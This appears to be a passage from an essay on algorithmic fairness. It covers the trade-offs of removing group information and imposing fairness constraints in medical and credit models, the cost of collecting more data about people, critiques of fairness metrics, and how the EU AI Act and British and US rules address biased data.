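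- effective: P(Y | X_D, X_G) ≠ P(Y | X_D) in the training data
- harmless: P(Y | X_D, X_G) = P(Y | X_D) in the data the model meets in use

If both datasets have the same distribution, the method cannot be both effective and harmless, because the group features would have to both help and not help. The method makes sense only if the developer believes that the training data contain a misleading pattern that will disappear in use. The proof assumes that an ordinary model ignores irrelevant features, which may not be true when data are scarce.

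The experiments used five sets of medical images and 660 training runs. When the training and test images came from the same source, removing group information left accuracy unchanged or lower for both groups in all 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. The researchers then damaged one group's training data by dropping cases, corrupting images or corrupting labels, and tested the models on undamaged data. Removal improved accuracy for that group only when its images were corrupted and the group was easy to recognise from an image. If the group was hard to recognise, removal greatly reduced accuracy for both groups, perhaps because the model could not discard signs of the group without also discarding signs of the disease.

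My invented example with the shadow is therefore optimistic, because dropping cases also made the disease look more or less common in one group, and removal helped little there. A hospital would also struggle to check whether the method had worked, because the test needs undamaged data, and a hospital that had such data could train on them instead.

Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model with the least demographic information in its features gave smaller gaps between groups at new hospitals. That fits the theory, because patterns often change between hospitals. But they measured only the gaps, which can also shrink because a model gets worse for the group it served best.

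### Constraints that harm the people they should protect

Another approach requires decisions to satisfy a fairness criterion without changing the data. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) examined how this would affect screening for type 2 diabetes. They trained models on data from about 18,000 people in a US health survey that includes laboratory results. Following earlier research, they assumed that a blood test is worth its cost and inconvenience for anyone whose risk of diabetes is above 1.5%.

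| Policy | White patients | Asian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Screen everyone with a risk above 1.5% | 76% screened; 1.7% of those with diabetes missed | 93% screened; under 0.1% of those with diabetes missed |
| Same cutoff, but leave race and ethnicity out of the model | About 9% screened who would be better off without a test | Nearly 14% not screened who would benefit |
| Screen 85% of each group | Cutoff falls to about 1% | Cutoff rises to about 2.5% |
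| Miss 0.7% of those with diabetes in each group | Cutoff falls to 0.9% | Cutoff rises to 2.5% |

Without race and ethnicity, the model gives a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk of about 1.15%. The true rate among Asian patients with that score is close to 2%, so a doctor who followed the model would wrongly skip the test. Like the other two constraints, leaving out race and ethnicity means that some white patients are tested unnecessarily and some Asian patients who need the test do not get it.

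This is strong evidence against the constraints in this setting, where people largely agree on what the test is for and the survey measured diabetes well. The harm to each person can be small, though. Someone with a 1.4% risk loses very little by taking a test that becomes worthwhile at 1.5%. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also accept that there may be good reasons to keep race out of medicine, such as guarding against the belief that races are biologically distinct. The case for following risk estimates is weaker in courts, where the estimates may reflect the mistakes of the police.

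The expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) builds on a theorem by Nilforoshan and colleagues to show that common fairness criteria usually rule out the policies that best serve an institution's own goals, including diversity. Lawmakers have tried to make such criteria compulsory. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required equal error rates across groups in pretrial risk assessments, but it did not pass.

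Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend starting with the most accurate risk estimates available and treating people with similar risks alike. This can mean using a protected attribute such as sex. Women are less likely than men with similar criminal histories to commit a violent crime in the future, so a model that ignores sex overestimates women's risk. Wisconsin therefore uses separate tools for men and women.

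A lender can follow this rule and still discriminate by choosing crude features. Suppose half the applicants in a neighbourhood have a 95% chance of repaying and the other half have a 45% chance, with the same mix in every racial group. A bank that looks only at the neighbourhood scores them all at 70%. The score is calibrated within groups, but if the bank requires 86%, it will refuse everyone there, including those with a 95% chance of repaying. If most residents belong to a minority, the result is redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to minority areas.

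Diabetes tests are also unusual because a health system could afford to screen everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues contrast this with college admissions, where places are limited and people disagree about how to weigh diversity against academic preparation. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues illustrate such a conflict with a simulated city that has $10,000 to spend on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing and be arrested. Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. Spending the money to maximise attendance gets 730 more people to court, but only about 30% of the rides go to Black residents. Raising their share to 50% reduces the gain to 710 people, and the city would still have to decide whether the equal split is worth 20 fewer appearances.

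### A national correction and its local effects

Setting a different cutoff for each group can equalise a measure between groups nationally while making it less equal in some places. In this invented example, a model is meant to identify people with high incomes, and each group's high earners are split equally between two states.

| Share of people with high incomes identified | State 1 | State 2 | Both states |
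|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Group B, before correction | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Group B, after a lower cutoff everywhere | 60% | 100% | 80% |

The national gap has disappeared. But group B is still 20 percentage points behind in the first state, and it is now 20 points ahead in the second, where there was no gap before.

Ruggieri, Alvarez and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Trust Fair-AI?*, found this pattern in US census data. They trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000, then set a separate cutoff for each racial group to equalise true positive rates nationally. The average gap between a group's true positive rate and the overall rate fell from 25.8 percentage points to 11.9, but some gaps within states got worse. In Connecticut, for example, the correction turned an advantage for Asian people into a disadvantage. Accuracy fell by as much as 10% in some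 places.

The correction therefore helped on average. Correcting five clusters of similar states separately reduced the average gap slightly further, to 10.5 points, with less loss of accuracy. Some racial groups are very small in some states, so part of the local variation may be due to chance.

### What it costs to collect more data

Getting better data often means collecting more detailed information about people whom institutions already watch closely. A bank could learn more about recent immigrants with short credit histories by collecting their phone and rent records, but the immigrants would have to give up more privacy than other customers to get a loan. A police force that sends more patrols to a neighbourhood to improve its crime data will also stop more of the people who live there.

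Detailed records can also make people identifiable without their names. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 patients, of whom 500 belong to a small ethnic minority. Dividing each group by sex, ten age bands and 25 postcodes produces 500 combinations. On average, each combination contains one minority patient and 199 others. Someone who knows a minority patient's sex, age and postcode could probably find their record. An auditor needs this detail to find errors that affect small groups, but it poses the greatest privacy risk to the people the audit is most meant to protect.

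The Royal Statistical Society, a British professional body, says in *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026) that AI increases the risk of re-identification because models can pick out individuals from complex patterns in supposedly anonymous health data. It also warns that summary statistics or synthetic data can reveal identities when combined with other sources. The society wants regulators to test datasets against realistic attempts to identify people. A small random sample, collected with consent, would expose fewer people than a permanent record of everyone's ethnicity.

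### Choices that the data cannot settle

An institution with perfect records would still have to decide what to predict. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) discusses algorithms that allocate donated organs. Such algorithms could aim to save the most lives or add the most years of life, but many people also care about who deserves an organ. Narayanan says the move to algorithms has favoured maximising benefits over other values without much public debate.

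He explains part of the difficulty with the political scientist Charles Lindblom's 1959 argument that people often discover how much they value safety or freedom only when they compare specific policies. Officials can therefore agree on a policy without agreeing on its aims, but a developer has to specify an aim before training a model. If nobody else specifies one, the developer may choose whichever aim is easiest to program.

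Deciding which disparities are justified also depends on whose interests count. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, imagines a company that promotes the employees it expects to add most to its profits. It passes over two Black employees because a model predicts that one will have children and the other will care for elderly relatives, which might make them less available outside normal hours. An economist finds no discrimination, since the company is maximising profit.

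Kasy objects that most definitions of fairness build in the decision-maker's goals. He would instead judge decisions by their effect on people's welfare, giving more weight to those who are worse off. His criticism is persuasive for definitions that excuse a disparity whenever the predicted outcome explains it, but it does not fit demographic parity, which ignores that outcome. His alternative also requires a value judgement, because someone has to choose the weights.

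The choice of cutoff determines who is harmed by mistakes. Narayanan describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a particular crime or spend a given time in jail. If people consider a month in jail as bad as being burgled, jailing a defendant for a month to prevent a burglary is worthwhile only if the defendant would otherwise be certain to commit one. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool could identify people dangerous enough to justify detention before trial. Answers to hypothetical questions are imperfect evidence, but the survey weighs the harm of jail against the harm of crime, which most comparisons of judges and algorithms leave out.

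An agency should also ask whether it needs a model. Suppose it has $100,000 to help families at $1,000 each, and half of the applicants are in severe need. A lottery would help 100 families, about 50 of them in severe need. If a model costs $20,000, the agency can help only 80 families, so more than 62.5% of them must be in severe need for the model to reach more such families than the lottery. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under some conditions, spending on wider access does more good than spending on better predictions.

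### Whether tools work and people can appeal

Narayanan argues that asking whether an algorithm is fair is a category error, because fairness is a property of the whole system that makes a decision. Focusing on the algorithm lets researchers set aside the organisation that uses it and the society around it. Andrew Selbst and colleagues named this mistake the "framing trap" in 2019.

Kentucky's use of risk assessments for bail shows how much a tool's effects can depend on how judges in different places use it. Within each county, the release rates of Black and white defendants rose by similar amounts. But judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in racially mixed cities did, so white defendants benefited more overall, a disparity that an audit of the risk scores alone would not have found.

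A useless tool can also do well on fairness metrics. A hiring program that ignored every application and accepted 30% of people at random would satisfy demographic parity. It would also satisfy equalized odds, because good and bad candidates in every group would have the same chance of being accepted. Narayanan says that companies selling hiring software advertise their bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never allowed independent tests of whether their products predict job performance. Journalists found that Retorio, a video interview tool, scored the same candidate much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. Even if such a tool treats racial groups equally, applicants still have to perform for software that may score them on irrelevant details such as their furniture.

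Being unable to appeal a decision can do more damage than a difference in error rates. In the Netherlands, a system for detecting welfare fraud led to a scandal that brought down the government in 2021. Narayanan uses it as an example of automated accusations, often based on faulty data, that people could not challenge. Equalising the rate of false accusations between groups would not have given innocent families a way to appeal.

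He also asks what people would have thought of COMPAS if its false positive rates had been equal. They could still have objected to jailing people for crimes they had not committed, or to scores that defendants could not understand or contest.

Narayanan acknowledges that some discriminatory systems were repaired or withdrawn. Facebook changed how it delivers advertisements, Amazon scrapped a gender-biased CV-screening program, and a British police force changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. He thinks none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and legal pressure. He considers such cases rare, but a small number of repairs does not show that measurement is ineffective, since nobody knows how many systems companies improved to avoid a scandal.

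Measurement can also reveal harms that no individual could see. A Black patient whom the health-care algorithm passed over could not have known that white patients with the same score were healthier. Even the Kentucky finding depended on comparing groups within and across counties. Narayanan notes that bias is easier to measure in a centralised automated system than in thousands of separate human decisions. He accepts metrics as warning signs but objects to treating them as targets. That position is easier to defend than his essay's title suggests, and it is compatible with most statistical methods for finding the cause of a disparity.

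### What the rules require

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the data behind high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative" for their intended purpose. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to postpone them. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products. The stand-alone category includes AI for employment, education, credit and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review.

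Companies often cannot lawfully use the sensitive data they need to compare groups in an audit. The amendment also addresses this problem, through a new Article 4a that lets them process data such as ethnicity or health when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, companies may do this only if synthetic or anonymous data would be inadequate, and they must limit re-use, keep the data secure and delete them once they have corrected the bias. Deletion protects people's privacy, but a company that wants to check for new biases later may have to collect the data again.

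In Britain, which relies mainly on existing regulators, the Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) recommends stricter standards of evidence, though its recommendations have no legal force. Anyone who uses AI for high-stakes decisions should check whether the people it assesses resemble those in its training data, and show how well it performs under distribution shift. Regulators should require results for subgroups, with measures of uncertainty. The society criticises public claims about live facial recognition that leave out such details. It also wants regulators to be able to make companies produce new evidence about high-risk systems.

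Reporting uncertainty matters because fixed limits can mislead. A common American test, the four-fifths rule, flags a group whose selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. Suppose an employer selects half of a large group, and each of the ten people in a small group has the same 50% chance of selection. The employer has a 17% probability of selecting three or fewer of the ten and failing the test by luck. Another employer that selects 50% of 50,000 people in one group and 42% of 50,000 in a second group passes, even though it selects 4,000 fewer people from the second group. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes replacing fixed limits with statistical tests that adapt to the size of each group.

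US disparate-impact law, which applies regardless of intent, comes mainly from federal statutes on matters such as employment and housing. Corbett-Davies and Goel noted in 2018 that some states, including California and Illinois, have broader laws. Federal enforcement has since weakened. In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute or stop private lawsuits under one.

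US law also limits the available remedies. A separate cutoff for each race could itself count as intentional discrimination, and in 2023 the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions.

The rules cover some causes of unfairness better than others. Article 10 clearly applies to a lender whose records include too few women. Its effect on the health-care algorithm is less clear, because the cost data were accurate and covered many Black patients. The 2024 text requires developers to state what they assume their data measure, which might draw attention to a poor label, but they still have to recognise that cost is a bad measure of illness. Selective labels are even harder to catch, because approved borrowers can match all applicants on every recorded feature and still differ in their chance of repaying.

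The Royal Statistical Society's proposals would do more to expose a model that relies on rulers in skin photos, since it would probably fail when tested on photos from a new clinic. Disparate-impact law can apply to a disparity with any of these causes, but the person suing has to connect the disparity to a particular policy. An employer can also defend an accurate prediction as a business necessity, so the law may permit disparities that better data would not remove.

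None of these rules gives an auditor a general method for deciding which variables to adjust for. The AI Act bans some uses of AI and requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But in areas such as hiring and credit, it generally leaves each organisation to decide whether to automate a decision.
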